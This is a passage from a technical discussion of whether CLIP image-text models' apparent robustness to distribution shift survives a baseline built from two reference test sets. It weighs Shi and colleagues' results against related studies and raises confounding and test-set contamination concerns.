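Fitting a plane only makes sense if shifted accuracy follows a regular trend among models trained on the same data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) show in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that shifted accuracy can fall as reference accuracy rises. They used the tissue slides on which Miller and colleagues had found no clear trend. They took ten networks trained with different random seeds and retrained the last layer of each many times, for one to ten passes through the data. They also trained more versions with a method that pushes models to rely on different features. Among models built on the same network, higher reference accuracy often went with lower accuracy on slides from a new hospital. They found inverse patterns to varying degrees on four of five other datasets.

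They attribute this to features that help on the reference set but mislead on the shifted one. For example, if cows mostly stand on grass in the reference photos and on sand in the shifted ones, relying on the background raises a model's reference accuracy and lowers its shifted accuracy. A plane could fit a steady decline by giving reference accuracy a negative weight, but "better than expected from ordinary accuracy" would then reward models for being worse at the original task. No plane fits if shifted accuracy first rises with reference accuracy and then falls, as it does in some of these experiments.

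A narrow choice of models can hide the inverse pattern. When Teney and colleagues plotted only ordinary models trained for ten passes and pooled all the starting networks, the points formed a vertical band instead. They regard the shift between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 as mild and the usual upward trend as holding there, so their results do not undermine those fits. For a new shifted test set, the trend needs checking separately within each training set, on models that vary in more than size. Shi and colleagues suggest using their method only where the fit is good enough, but do not propose a threshold.

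The reference sets should also be closer to each other than to the shifted set, so that accuracy on either can count as ordinary accuracy for every model. Shi and colleagues argue that photos from ImageNet, YFCC and LAION resemble one another more than they resemble sketches. This makes the requirement plausible for ImageNet-Sketch, but it is doubtful for ImageNet-V2, because ImageNet models don't lose much more accuracy on ImageNet-V2 than on LAIONet.

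The plane fits ImageNet-V2 best, so a good fit does not require this condition. The condition is needed to interpret the residual correctly. If a reference set already contains images like those in the shifted set, skill on the shifted images is counted as ordinary accuracy instead of effective robustness. This is more likely with large web collections. *LAION-C*, which introduces a benchmark of new image distortions, points out that web-scraped training data already contain familiar ones such as blur and compression artefacts.

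The method also requires knowing what data every model was trained on, so it can't be used directly on models with private training data. It is meant for comparing models trained on different data. Among models that share a training set, using one reference set can give quite different rankings from using two. Shi and colleagues measure the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. It is 0.97 for the ImageNet models on ObjectNet in the LAION comparison, but −0.49 for the LAION models on ImageNet-V2. Those LAION models differ from the plane by only about half a point, so small errors can reorder them. For models that share a training set, Shi and colleagues recommend keeping the single-reference measure and using the two-reference one as a supplement.

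The formula can extend to more than two datasets by adding a term for each, but the work grows quickly. Every new dataset needs its own reference set and models, and the test sets have fewer classes in common. Training models on mixtures of datasets adds even more work. Comparing the six web sources that Nguyen and colleagues studied would involve 15 pairs and, at about 50 mixed-data models per pair, some 750 training runs.

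Nguyen and colleagues also averaged the outputs of a CLIP model trained on YFCC and one trained on LAION, and the combination fell on the same accuracy trend as a single model trained on an equal mixture of the two datasets. Averaged pairs might therefore replace some of the mixed-data models, but this would first need testing for pairs that combine a CLIP model with an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

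## What remains of CLIP's advantage with two reference sets

When the baseline includes both reference sets, image-text models lose most of their apparent advantage. The table gives the average effective robustness, in percentage points, that Shi and colleagues report for each group of models. The single reference set is ImageNet in the first six rows and CIFAR-10 in the last three.

| Comparison | Training data | Models | One reference set | Two reference sets |
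|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | 36 | −1.57 ± 1.20 | 0.07 ± 1.68 |
| | YFCC | 13 | 2.59 ± 2.43 | 0.77 ± 0.85 |
| | Both | 54 | 0.73 ± 1.96 | −0.03 ± 1.06 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | 37 | −5.05 ± 2.21 | −0.02 ± 1.53 |
| | LAION | 14 | 5.96 ± 4.96 | 0.00 ± 0.52 |
| | Both | 56 | 3.32 ± 4.63 | 0.16 ± 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 21 | −1.43 ± 0.53 | −0.76 ± 0.63 |
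| | ImageNet | 89 | 2.58 ± 1.32 | 0.04 ± 0.67 |
| | Both | 38 | −0.24 ± 1.58 | 0.28 ± 1.04 |

The first two comparisons average over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. The third uses three shifted test sets with CIFAR-10's ten classes. The number after ± is the standard deviation across the models in each group, not the uncertainty of the average.

With two reference sets, average effective robustness falls from 2.59 to 0.77 points for the YFCC models and from 5.96 to 0.00 for the LAION models. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the ImageNet models show the apparent gain, which falls from 2.58 to 0.04. None of those models learned from web captions, so a gain like this can appear and disappear without image-text training.

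### What zero means in these results

The single-reference figures are not directly comparable with those from earlier studies of CLIP, because Shi and colleagues also fit this baseline to all the models in the comparison. Against a line fitted only to ImageNet models, CLIP's whole lead counts as its effective robustness. A line fitted to both groups runs between their different trends, so part of the lead appears as a positive figure for the LAION models (5.96) and the rest as a negative figure for the ImageNet models (−5.05).

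The difference between the two groups is therefore more informative than either figure alone. Against an ImageNet-only line, the LAION models' effective robustness would probably be closer to the full difference of 11 points, but not equal to it, because the slope of the line would change too. The next table gives the difference for each shifted test set, which is the caption-trained models' average minus the ImageNet models' average.

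| Shifted test set | YFCC lead, one reference set | YFCC lead, two | LAION lead, one reference set | LAION lead, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.92 | 0.03 | 2.63 | −0.08 |
| ImageNet-R | 6.24 | 1.48 | 18.93 | −0.11 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 3.15 | 0.75 | 16.34 | −0.38 |
| ObjectNet | 4.31 | 0.53 | 6.14 | 0.63 |
| Average | 4.16 | 0.70 | 11.01 | 0.02 |

The LAION models' lead of 16 to 19 points on drawings and other renditions disappears. The YFCC models keep about a sixth of their smaller lead, mostly on ImageNet-R.

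It is hard to say whether the YFCC models' remaining advantage is real. On every test set except ImageNet-V2, they average 0.89 to 1.27 points above the plane. Each of these averages is smaller than the baseline's mean absolute error on the same test set, but a consistent deviation in one direction across 13 models is stronger evidence than a deviation of that size in one model. However, these models all trained on samples of the same images and use only two network designs, so they provide much less evidence than 13 independent models would.

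The LAION average is zero partly because positive and negative deviations cancel. The LAION models are 1.77 points above the plane on ObjectNet, 1.10 below it on ImageNet-Sketch and 0.65 below on ImageNet-R. However, the ObjectNet figure is weak evidence about LAION, because the ImageNet models are also above the plane there, by 1.14 points, while the mixed-data models are below it.

The small standard deviation limits how far strong models could be above the plane and weak ones below it while still averaging near zero. With 14 models and a standard deviation of 0.52, no LAION model's average over the four test sets can be more than about 1.9 points from zero. The LAION models differed much more with one reference set. On ImageNet-R, their standard deviation was 8.84 points, compared with 1.05 with two. The spread with one reference set was most likely larger because the trends for ImageNet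 and LAION models diverge as accuracy rises, so the best LAION models had much larger apparent gains than the group average.

### Where the fit improves

The second reference set improves the fit on every shifted test set, but by very different amounts. The table gives R² for each comparison with one reference set and with two.

| Shifted test set | ImageNet and YFCC, one reference set | ImageNet and YFCC, two | ImageNet and LAION, one reference set | ImageNet and LAION, two |
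|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.879 | 0.965 | 0.216 | 0.982 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.928 | 0.945 | 0.281 | 0.937 |
| ObjectNet | 0.903 | 0.936 | 0.849 | 0.906 |

The biggest improvements in the LAION comparison are on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. ImageNet accuracy alone explains about a fifth of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy across the whole population of models (R² = 0.216), though it can still predict well within each group. The pooled line fits poorly because LAION models do far better on renditions than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy. Adding LAION accuracy to the baseline reduces the unexplained share from 78% to 2% and the mean absolute error (MAE) from 9.23 points to 1.32. On ImageNet-Sketch, the MAE falls from 7.90 points to 2.10.

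*LCA-on-the-Line* (Shi, Gare and colleagues, 2024) found the same failure in a different pool of models, 36 ImageNet classifiers and 39 image-text models. ImageNet accuracy alone predicted accuracy well on ImageNet-V2 (R² = 0.962) but poorly on ObjectNet (0.273), ImageNet-Sketch (0.075) and ImageNet-R (0.020). This supports the case against using ImageNet as the only baseline for such mixed populations, though the paper does not test using two reference sets.

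On ObjectNet, the second reference set removes only about a third of the unexplained variation in either comparison. Much of the remaining variation is among the ImageNet models. In the LAION comparison, their effective robustness on ObjectNet has a standard deviation of 4.48 points with one reference set and 4.18 with two. These models differ on ObjectNet for reasons other than their accuracy on ImageNet or LAION images, so the second reference set cannot reduce the spread much. With a spread this large, a model a few points above the ObjectNet plane is not unusual.

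### Models left out of the fit

As a harder test of the plane, Shi and colleagues also evaluated models that they had not used to fit it. Some came from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains and publishes CLIP models. Others came from *SLIP*, a 2021 paper in which Mu, Kirillov and colleagues trained models on YFCC-15M, some with ordinary CLIP and some with their own method, SLIP. SLIP also trains the image network to produce similar outputs for differently altered copies of the same picture.

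Shi and colleagues also took CLIP models they had trained themselves and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on ImageNet. They tested the fine-tuned models and versions made with WiSE-FT, a method from *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021). WiSE-FT averages the values of each network weight before and after fine-tuning, here in equal parts.

The first column of figures in the next table gives average effective robustness with ImageNet as the only reference set. The other columns use two reference sets.

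| Models | Average, one reference set | Average, two | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, YFCC | 5.98 | 1.26 | −0.33 | 3.12 | 2.49 | −0.22 |
| OpenCLIP, LAION | 22.59 | 1.30 | 0.38 | 7.49 | −1.31 | −1.35 |
| CLIP from Mu and colleagues, YFCC | 5.35 | −1.34 | −0.83 | −1.86 | −4.16 | 1.49 |
| SLIP, YFCC | 10.56 | 3.19 | −0.12 | 5.75 | 2.11 | 5.02 |
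| Fine-tuned CLIP, YFCC | −0.99 | −0.25 | 0.77 | −1.82 | 3.16 | −3.11 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP, LAION | −1.29 | 2.01 | 0.51 | 2.27 | 7.50 | −2.26 |
| WiSE-FT, YFCC | 3.30 | 1.63 | 1.05 | 1.76 | 4.41 | −0.68 |
| WiSE-FT, LAION | 8.29 | 4.68 | 0.81 | 7.40 | 10.21 | 0.31 |

OpenCLIP's LAION models are the most demanding test of the two-reference plane for zero-shot models. They are vision transformers trained on LAION-400M, while the LAION models used to fit the plane are ResNets trained on at most 15 million pairs. With ImageNet as the only reference, the OpenCLIP models are 39.80 points above the baseline on ImageNet-R and 38.92 points above it on ImageNet-Sketch. The plane, though fitted to much weaker models, predicts their ImageNet-Sketch accuracy to within 1.31 points. This is strong evidence that most of the apparent gain is associated with high accuracy on ordinary LAION images.

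The average of 1.30 still makes the plane look more accurate than it is, because shortfalls of about 1.3 points on ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet partly offset an excess of 7.49 on ImageNet-R. The MAE, which does not let errors cancel, averages 2.63 points over the four test sets. The excess on ImageNet-R is nearly six times the plane's MAE for the models in the fit. Renditions in LAION may contribute to this excess, since *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024) found that CLIP models trained only on LAION's photographs had much less effective robustness on renditions, measured against ImageNet accuracy.

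The OpenCLIP figures for LAION probably describe a single training run. Their standard deviations are small, at most 0.23 points with two reference sets. A list of OpenCLIP's downloadable models, quoted in a reply to mikelee-dev's GitHub question *datasets for pretrained models*, includes two LAION-400M versions of this network, labelled "e31" and "e32". These look like snapshots saved after consecutive passes through the same training data. If so, the excess on ImageNet-R comes from one run, and it could reflect the network design, the larger training set or an error in extending the plane to stronger models.

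The YFCC results suggest that such details can matter a lot. Both OpenCLIP's YFCC models and the ordinary CLIP models from Mu and colleagues learned from YFCC captions. On ImageNet-Sketch, however, OpenCLIP's models are 2.49 points above the plane and those from Mu and colleagues are 4.16 points below it, a gap of 6.7 points. For the models from Mu and colleagues, adding the second reference set makes the ImageNet-Sketch predictions less accurate, raising the MAE from 1.49 to 4.16 points.

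Such failures are uncommon. Across the table's 32 combinations of model group and shifted test set, the two-reference baseline has a lower MAE in 27, a higher MAE in four and the same MAE in one. Three of the four failures are on ImageNet-Sketch, and the fourth is on ImageNet-V2, where the difference is less than 0.1 points.

### SLIP and WiSE-FT

SLIP keeps 3.19 points of effective robustness, which is also much less than the 10.56 it has with a single reference set. The ordinary CLIP models from Mu and colleagues are a useful comparison because they were trained on the same dataset and also use vision transformers. SLIP's average is 4.5 points higher than theirs. The difference is largest on ImageNet-R (7.6 points) and ImageNet-Sketch (6.3), and smallest on ImageNet-V2 (0.7).

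Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this because SLIP trains on altered copies of the images as well as the originals, so the YFCC reference set may no longer match its training distribution. If the YFCC test understates SLIP's in-distribution accuracy, the plane would predict too low an accuracy under distribution shift and create an apparent robustness gain, just as a single ImageNet baseline does for CLIP.

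That caution is reasonable, but it cannot apply to every use of altered images. Ordinary classifiers also train on cropped and otherwise altered pictures, and Shi and colleagues accept such basic alterations. If any method that rises above the plane counts as having changed its training distribution, no training method could show effective robustness. Training CLIP on the same altered copies, but without SLIP's additional objective, would help separate the effect of the images from that of the objective.

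It is unclear what WiSE-FT's training distribution is, because its weights did not come directly from training on any dataset. They are an average of the weights of the original CLIP model, which was trained on captioned web images, and those of a version fine-tuned on ImageNet. Wortsman and colleagues reported that WiSE-FT improved accuracy on five shifted test sets by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods, while raising ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. The choice of reference set affects the size of the gain in effective robustness but not these accuracy gains.

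Among models pretrained on LAION, WiSE-FT models have 9.6 points more effective robustness than ordinary fine-tuned models when ImageNet is the only reference set, and 2.7 points more with two reference sets. Among models pretrained on YFCC, the difference falls from 4.3 to 1.9 points.

The largest remainder in the table, 10.21 points for WiSE-FT on ImageNet-Sketch, is only 2.7 points higher than the 7.50 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same test set. Wortsman and colleagues developed WiSE-FT because ordinary fine-tuning tends to reduce robustness, so such a large remainder for ordinary fine-tuning suggests that the plane underpredicts the accuracy of fine-tuned LAION models in general.

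### How strongly to state the result

Shi and colleagues say in their abstract that CLIP's gains "diminish", but their conclusion says that zero-shot CLIP models do not have better effective robustness than standard classifiers. The abstract's wording fits the numbers better.

CLIP's remaining advantage can fairly be called "much smaller" for every group of zero-shot models, whether or not the group was included in the fit. It can also be called "near zero on average" across the four test sets, since the group averages range from −1.34 to 1.30 points. But an excess on ImageNet-R cancels a shortfall on ObjectNet in that average, so it isn't useful to someone who needs to classify a particular kind of image, such as paintings.

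ImageNet-V2 is the only test set where the results justify saying that CLIP has no advantage left, and even there only to within about a point. Every group of zero-shot CLIP models averages within 0.83 points of the plane on that test set. On the others, the fit is typically off by one to three points for models it didn't include, so it could miss a modest real advantage. The 7.49-point gap on ImageNet-R still needs an explanation.

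All of these wordings are consistent with CLIP doing well on shifted images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) ranked a large collection of models by actual accuracy on such images, and image-text models took 14 of the top 15 places. The best image-text model reached 87%, compared with 79% for the best model trained on a large dataset without text or labels. The paper suggests that language probably contributes to this lead, but the ranking cannot test that idea because it does not separate robustness from better ordinary accuracy on web images.

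### Later work

No one seems to have published a replication of the two-reference fit between 2024 and 2026, so the evidence still comes from one set of training runs and two automatically labelled test sets. Later papers have mostly cited the result or continued with the older measure. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite it in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* for the point that reference distributions affect the accuracy trend. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* still measures CLIP against a line fitted to standard ImageNet models. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) extends effective robustness to individual visual factors, such as shape and pattern, and finds CLIP models ahead of other ImageNet models on six of the ten factors.

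The closest thing to an extension is *LCA-on-the-Line*, which looks for a better predictor within ImageNet instead of adding another reference set. It uses WordNet, a hierarchical database of concepts, to measure how serious a model's mistakes are. Mistaking a cat for a dog counts as less serious than mistaking it for a car. One CLIP model scored 57.9% on ImageNet, well below an ordinary ResNet-50's 73.3%, but its mistakes were less serious on average and its ObjectNet accuracy was higher (39.8% against 31.6%).

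Across all 75 models, the seriousness of ImageNet mistakes gave an R² of 0.779 on ImageNet-R, 0.816 on ImageNet-Sketch and 0.915 on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-V2 it gave only 0.339, compared with 0.962 for ordinary accuracy. The method needs only one reference set, and the paper presents this as an advantage over the two-reference approach, which needs several test runs.

A second measurement taken on ImageNet, like accuracy on web images, brings image-text models and ordinary classifiers close to a common trend on the harder shifts. Closing the gap with web-image accuracy therefore does not prove that a mismatch between training data and reference set caused it. Both measurements could instead reflect a broader ability to recognise objects, which ImageNet accuracy measures poorly.

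## Testing whether the second reference set explains too much

A baseline with two reference sets may explain too much. If robust models also do better on web images, a baseline that includes accuracy on those images subtracts part of their robustness along with their ordinary accuracy. Shi and colleagues list several limitations of their method but do not discuss this one.

### CLIP models in the fit

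The residuals (the gaps between actual and predicted values) must average zero on the logit scale across a group of models that includes the CLIP models being evaluated. A sceptic could suspect that this requirement guarantees the result.

The second reference set does not explain too much, because the rule applies to the whole population and not to each group. The fit with one reference set obeys the same rule. In the LAION comparison, its residuals average 0.8 percentage points over all 107 models, yet the LAION models come out 11 points ahead of the ImageNet models. Most of the models left out of the fit are also closer to the two-reference plane than to the single-reference line.

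However, least squares also makes the residuals uncorrelated with X and Y, the logit accuracies on the two reference sets, and therefore with any weighted sum of the two. If some weighted sum had one value for every LAION model and a different value for every other model, it would label the models by training data, and the LAION models' residuals would average zero no matter how robust those models were.

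### Web accuracy as a label for the training data

The earlier example with invented numbers shows how such a label can absorb a real advantage. The rule there was Z = 0.6X + 0.4Y − 0.5, and group B had a real advantage of 0.5 on top of it, which raised model B's shifted accuracy from 47.5% to 59.9%. The difference Y − X was −1 for every model in group A and 1 for every model in group B. Adding 0.25 × (Y − X + 1) to the rule therefore gives group B its advantage and group A nothing:

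Z = 0.35X + 0.65Y − 0.25

This is also a plane, and every model in both groups lies exactly on it. A fit to these models would give group B no effective robustness, because its real advantage of 12.4 points would appear as a larger weight on web accuracy. This objection comes from the algebra, not from a published critique.

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, came close to testing how well real accuracies identify a model's training data. They sorted 39 models into 12 groups by training method and data, then trained a simple classifier to guess a model's group from its ImageNet accuracy. Adding a score from another test set usually helped little. The scores that helped most came from new images or video, such as ObjectNet and YouTube frames, rather than from altered ImageNet pictures. However, none of the groups consisted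 of image-text models, and accuracy on a LAION test set probably reveals much more about whether a model trained on LAION. Anyone with the accuracies that Shi and colleagues measured could check this directly.

The models trained on mixed data are a partial reply to the objection. Take a mixed model with X = 1 and Y = 1, for which the plane above predicts a shifted accuracy of 67.9%. Its actual accuracy depends on how much of group B's advantage it has:

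| Share of the advantage | Actual shifted accuracy | Distance from the plane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2% | −5.7 points |
| Half | 67.9% | 0 points |
| All | 73.1% | 5.2 points |

A mixed model would reveal the absorbed advantage in the first and last cases, but not if the advantage grows in step with Y − X. The undetectable case is plausible, given how smoothly the accuracy trend moved in the mixing experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, so the small errors on most of the left-out mixed models offer only limited reassurance.

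There is better evidence that web accuracy is more than a label marking the LAION models. A label would shift all of them by the same amount on the logit scale, which could not align two trends with different slopes. On ImageNet-R the trends seem to differ in slope, yet the second reference set still removed most of the spread among the LAION models, so web accuracy must carry some information about differences within the group. It could still be absorbing a real advantage that is larger in stronger models.

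### Controlling for a consequence of the training data

Even if web accuracy is a good measure of skill, it may be the wrong thing to hold constant. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2024), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, discuss variables that, when added to a regression, keep it from estimating the intended effect. One way to make this mistake is to control for a mediator, a step on the path from cause to outcome. *Not always towards the null*, a paper about this error in epidemiology, calls the result overadjustment bias.

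Suppose a drug reduces strokes from 10 to 6 per 1,000 patients a year, entirely by lowering blood pressure. Among patients with the same blood pressure, strokes are equally common with and without the drug. An analyst who controls for blood pressure will find no effect, although the drug prevents four strokes per 1,000 patients a year.

The bias can also reverse the sign of the estimated effect. If the drug prevented five strokes by lowering blood pressure and caused one through a side effect, it would prevent four overall. But after controlling for blood pressure, the analyst would see only the side effect and conclude that the drug causes strokes.

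Training data could work similarly. Varied web pictures may teach a model to recognise objects in many forms, and this skill may raise its accuracy on both the LAION test set and the shifted test sets. Comparing models with equal LAION accuracy would then remove much of the training data's benefit from the comparison. Some of the benefit could remain, because LAION accuracy measures the skill imperfectly.

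ImageNet accuracy also depends on the training data, so the traditional baseline too leaves out part of a training set's effect on accuracy under distribution shift. The two baselines leave out different parts, and which one is appropriate depends on the question.

### Two questions about robustness

A developer choosing training data may want to know whether one training set gives better accuracy on shifted images than another at the same ImageNet accuracy, and can use the baseline with ImageNet alone to find out. A researcher studying generalisation may instead want to know whether a model does better on shifted images than its accuracy on its own training distribution predicts. The two-reference baseline is meant to test this for models with different training data.

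The answers can differ without contradicting each other. In the simplified model without a real advantage, group B's shifted accuracy is 0.8 higher on the logit scale than group A's at the same ImageNet accuracy, so group B's training data are better by the developer's standard. But all the models lie on one plane, so neither group generalises better than its two reference accuracies predict.

This largely reconciles the main papers. Fang and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both asked the developer's question, because they compared models at a given ImageNet accuracy. Shi and colleagues contrast these two papers' conclusions about training data with their own finding that zero-shot CLIP has no gain. But training data can determine robustness at a given ImageNet accuracy even if CLIP has no gain once web accuracy is also held constant.

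Holding web accuracy constant is a mistake for the developer, because it removes a benefit that the developer wants to count. The researcher uses the method in order to hold web accuracy constant, so the drug example is no objection to that use. The label problem remains for the researcher, who is looking for a real advantage beyond both reference accuracies, because the plane's predictions may already include that advantage.

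*Interpreting CLIP* measures robustness relative to ImageNet and looks for a corresponding difference inside the networks. In many of the zero-shot CLIP models that were robust by this standard, the image network produced a few numbers for each picture that were far larger than the rest. The paper found no such outliers in ordinary ImageNet classifiers or in CLIP models trained only on captioned ImageNet pictures.

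This suggests that models above the ImageNet line differ from the others in what they have learned as well as in where they fall on a plot. It does not show that the outliers indicate robustness in the researcher's sense. They could simply be a sign of web training, since every model without robustness in the comparison had trained only on ImageNet pictures. CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet also lacked the outliers, although most kept some effective robustness.

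### Whether any extra test set would work

Shi and colleagues chose their second reference set to match the CLIP models' training data. If almost any additional test set improved the predictions as much, the better fit would not show that the match matters.

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) provide the largest body of evidence on this in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 versions of networks pre-trained on ImageNet and tested them on 172 pairs of reference and shifted datasets. For each pair, they fitted a straight line to predict shifted accuracy from reference accuracy, then checked whether other measurements correlated with the residuals.

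Accuracy on other shifted datasets predicted accuracy on the shifted test set even better than reference accuracy did, and it still added substantial information after accounting for reference accuracy. For a network fine-tuned on photographs and tested on sketches, for example, the other datasets included clip art and paintings. Within each pair of fine-tuning and test datasets, all the networks had been fine-tuned on the same data. The extra datasets therefore improved the predictions even though no group had an advantage on the reference set to correct for.

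For an ImageNet model, the LAION test set is another shifted dataset, so the finding makes a good fit weaker evidence of a mismatch. Extra test sets of new images helped, but artificially corrupted copies of the reference images did not. Accuracy on the corrupted copies had an average rank correlation of 0.44 with shifted accuracy, compared with 0.49 for ordinary reference accuracy. The 0.44 fell to 0.01 after Wenzel and colleagues adjusted for reference accuracy.

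Their result may also overstate how much a set of web photographs should help. Paintings and clip art are closer to sketches than most photographs are. In some of their tasks, almost all networks had similar reference accuracy but very different shifted accuracy, which left more variation for another measurement to explain. But on ImageNet-V2, one reference set already explains about 99% of the variation.

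A factor analysis in the same paper may explain why the other shifted datasets help. Factor analysis summarises many correlated scores with a few underlying factors, and four were enough here. One factor appeared strongly in almost all of the scores on shifted data and hardly at all in the other scores. Networks that did well on one shifted dataset therefore tended to do well on others, beyond what reference accuracy predicted.

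Djolonga and colleagues found something similar in their 39 models. They predicted each robustness score from ImageNet accuracy and tested how many independent patterns the residuals contained. Only one pattern was clearly stronger than in randomly shuffled data. If that pattern accounts for most of the remaining differences, ImageNet accuracy plus any good measure of the pattern would put models close to a plane, whether or not that measure matched any model's training data. This would fit the earlier finding that accounting for how serious a model's ImageNet mistakes are also brings the two kinds of model close to a common trend.

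A single pattern is unlikely to fully explain the results for image-text models. With only 39 models, weaker patterns would have been hard to detect. A single pattern also fits poorly with the results of Nguyen and colleagues, who found that Reddit pictures were the best training source for ObjectNet but Shutterstock pictures were best for ImageNet-Sketch. With a single pattern, the same source should have been best for both, unless differences in the training data had effects specific to each test.

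### Rankings among models with the same training data

The two baselines can also disagree about the order of models that share a training set. In this comparison, the single reference set is LAION for the LAION models and YFCC for the YFCC models, so there is no mismatch between training set and reference set to correct. Shi and colleagues report values of Kendall's τ, which can be used to calculate how many pairs of models change order. The 13 YFCC models form 78 pairs and the 14 LAION models form 91.

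| Shifted test set | τ, YFCC models | Pairs in opposite order | τ, LAION models | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.03 | 38 of 78 | −0.49 | 68 of 91 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.85 | 6 of 78 | 0.65 | 16 of 91 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.72 | 11 of 78 | −0.27 | 58 of 91 |
| ObjectNet | 0.26 | 29 of 78 | 0.65 | 16 of 91 |

Adding ImageNet as a second reference set reverses about three quarters of the comparisons among LAION models on ImageNet-V2 but fewer than a fifth on ImageNet-R.

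Small errors can reorder models as similar as these are on ImageNet-V2, but random errors alone should bring τ close to zero, not to −0.49. Two unrelated rankings of 14 models would give a value that low less than 1% of the time. Small differences in slope are a more likely cause. If the LAION models follow their own line and the single-reference baseline is slightly flatter, the strongest models will be furthest above that baseline. If the plane is slightly too steep for the same models, the strongest ones will be furthest below it. The two rankings would then be exact opposites even though no model is far from either baseline.

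The disagreement matters when choosing between two LAION models, but much less when comparing groups. Reordering models that are within about a point of each other cannot explain why an 11-point difference disappears.

### Two tests that could separate the explanations

A reference set unrelated to the training data would help show whether the match between the two matters. Shi and colleagues could test the models from their LAION comparison on the YFCC images they already have. None of those models were trained on YFCC, and the test would require no new training.

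The first test would replace the LAION test set with the YFCC one and keep ImageNet as the other reference. If the YFCC set predicted the accuracy of left-out models under distribution shift just as well, a good fit would not require a test set that matches the CLIP models' training data. If the LAION set did much better, the match would matter, but the label objection would remain, because the LAION set is probably also the better label.

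Using the YFCC set as the only reference would address that objection. A single accuracy cannot identify a model's training data if both groups cover the same range of scores, and neither group would benefit from having trained on the reference distribution. If the ImageNet and LAION models followed a common trend, that would be strong evidence against a real difference between them. If the LAION models were clearly above the ImageNet models, the plane may have hidden a real advantage.

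YFCC is not perfectly neutral, because its pictures come from Flickr, as many ImageNet pictures do, and its labels come from text, as LAION's do. A better reference set would contain hand-labelled photographs from a source that none of the models trained on, and several such sets would be better still.

A second test would leave a whole training source out of the fit. This would be harder than the test Shi and colleagues ran, because their left-out models differ from the fitted ones in design, size or training method, but their web images still come from YFCC or LAION. The new test could fit the plane without any LAION models and use it to predict them, or fit it to models trained on five of the six web sources that Nguyen and colleagues studied and use it to predict models trained on the sixth.

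In the invented example, a model from a third source could reveal that the plane had absorbed group B's advantage. Suppose the model has X = 0.5, Y = 0.5 and no real advantage. The original rule gives it a shifted accuracy of 50%, but the plane predicts 56.2%, so the model would fall 6.2 points below the prediction. A plane that had not absorbed the advantage would predict 50%.

A successful prediction would be more informative than a failed one. The left-out source would have no reference set of its own, so a poor prediction could come from the same mismatch that the method is meant to correct. The difficulty of the test also depends on which source is left out. Nguyen and colleagues found that LAION and Conceptual Captions, another collection of web images, gave similar effective robustness on all four shifted test sets, so predicting one from the other would be fairly easy. Reddit and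 Shutterstock would be harder because models trained on them do best on different shifts.

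## Checking that the shifted test set is new to the model

Even with a perfect baseline, effective robustness is misleading if the shifted test set is not new to the model. Sketches are a shift for a model trained on ImageNet, which contains very few of them, but a model trained on web images may have seen millions. Familiar test images inflate effective robustness by raising the model's actual accuracy, whereas a mismatched reference set does so by lowering the predicted accuracy.

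*LAION-C* shows how large the second effect can be. It describes a network trained on LAION and ImageNet, then trained further on ImageNet photographs with the six distortions used in the test. The network's average accuracy on the distorted test images rose from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on undistorted ones fell from 99.8% to 99.2%. With any baseline that rises with reference accuracy, its effective robustness would rise by at least 30 points, although the only change was the extra training on the distortions.

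Training data can overlap with a test set by containing near-copies of its images (*sample contamination*) or other images in the same style, such as sketches of different objects (*domain contamination*). Mayilvahanan and colleagues drew this distinction in 2024. An earlier study by largely the same group had removed near-copies and close matches from the training data but left most of the other drawings and paintings.

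### Removing the images closest to the test set

In the earlier study, from 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues first looked for near-copies of the 50,889 ImageNet-Sketch images. They found that 1,553 of the images (3.1%) had a near-copy in LAION-400M, and only 18 had one in ImageNet's training data. Near-copies alone therefore cannot matter much, because accuracy would rise by only 3.1 points even if each of them turned a wrong answer into a right one.

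To find looser matches, they used a CLIP network to turn each picture into a list of numbers. The similarity of two pictures, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity between two images is 1 when the lists of numbers representing them point in the same direction. CLIP classified 35% of sketches correctly when the closest LAION image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% when LAION contained a near-copy. This correlation doesn't prove that the close matches helped, because typical-looking sketches may be both easier to recognise and more common on the web.

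Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran the stronger test, which was to remove the close matches from LAION and retrain. For each test image, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training data, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that picture was. For example, if the closest ImageNet picture to a sketch of a violin had a similarity of 0.6, they deleted all LAION images with a similarity above 0.6 to that sketch. Afterwards, no test image had a closer match in the remaining LAION data than in ImageNet's training data.

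They started from LAION-200M with ImageNet's training images added, and pruned it separately for each test set.

| Test set | Images removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.34 million | 50.21% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.74 million | 72.9% | 69.48% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.27 million | 59.7% | 59.84% |
| ObjectNet | 0.27 million | 43.99% | 43.73% |
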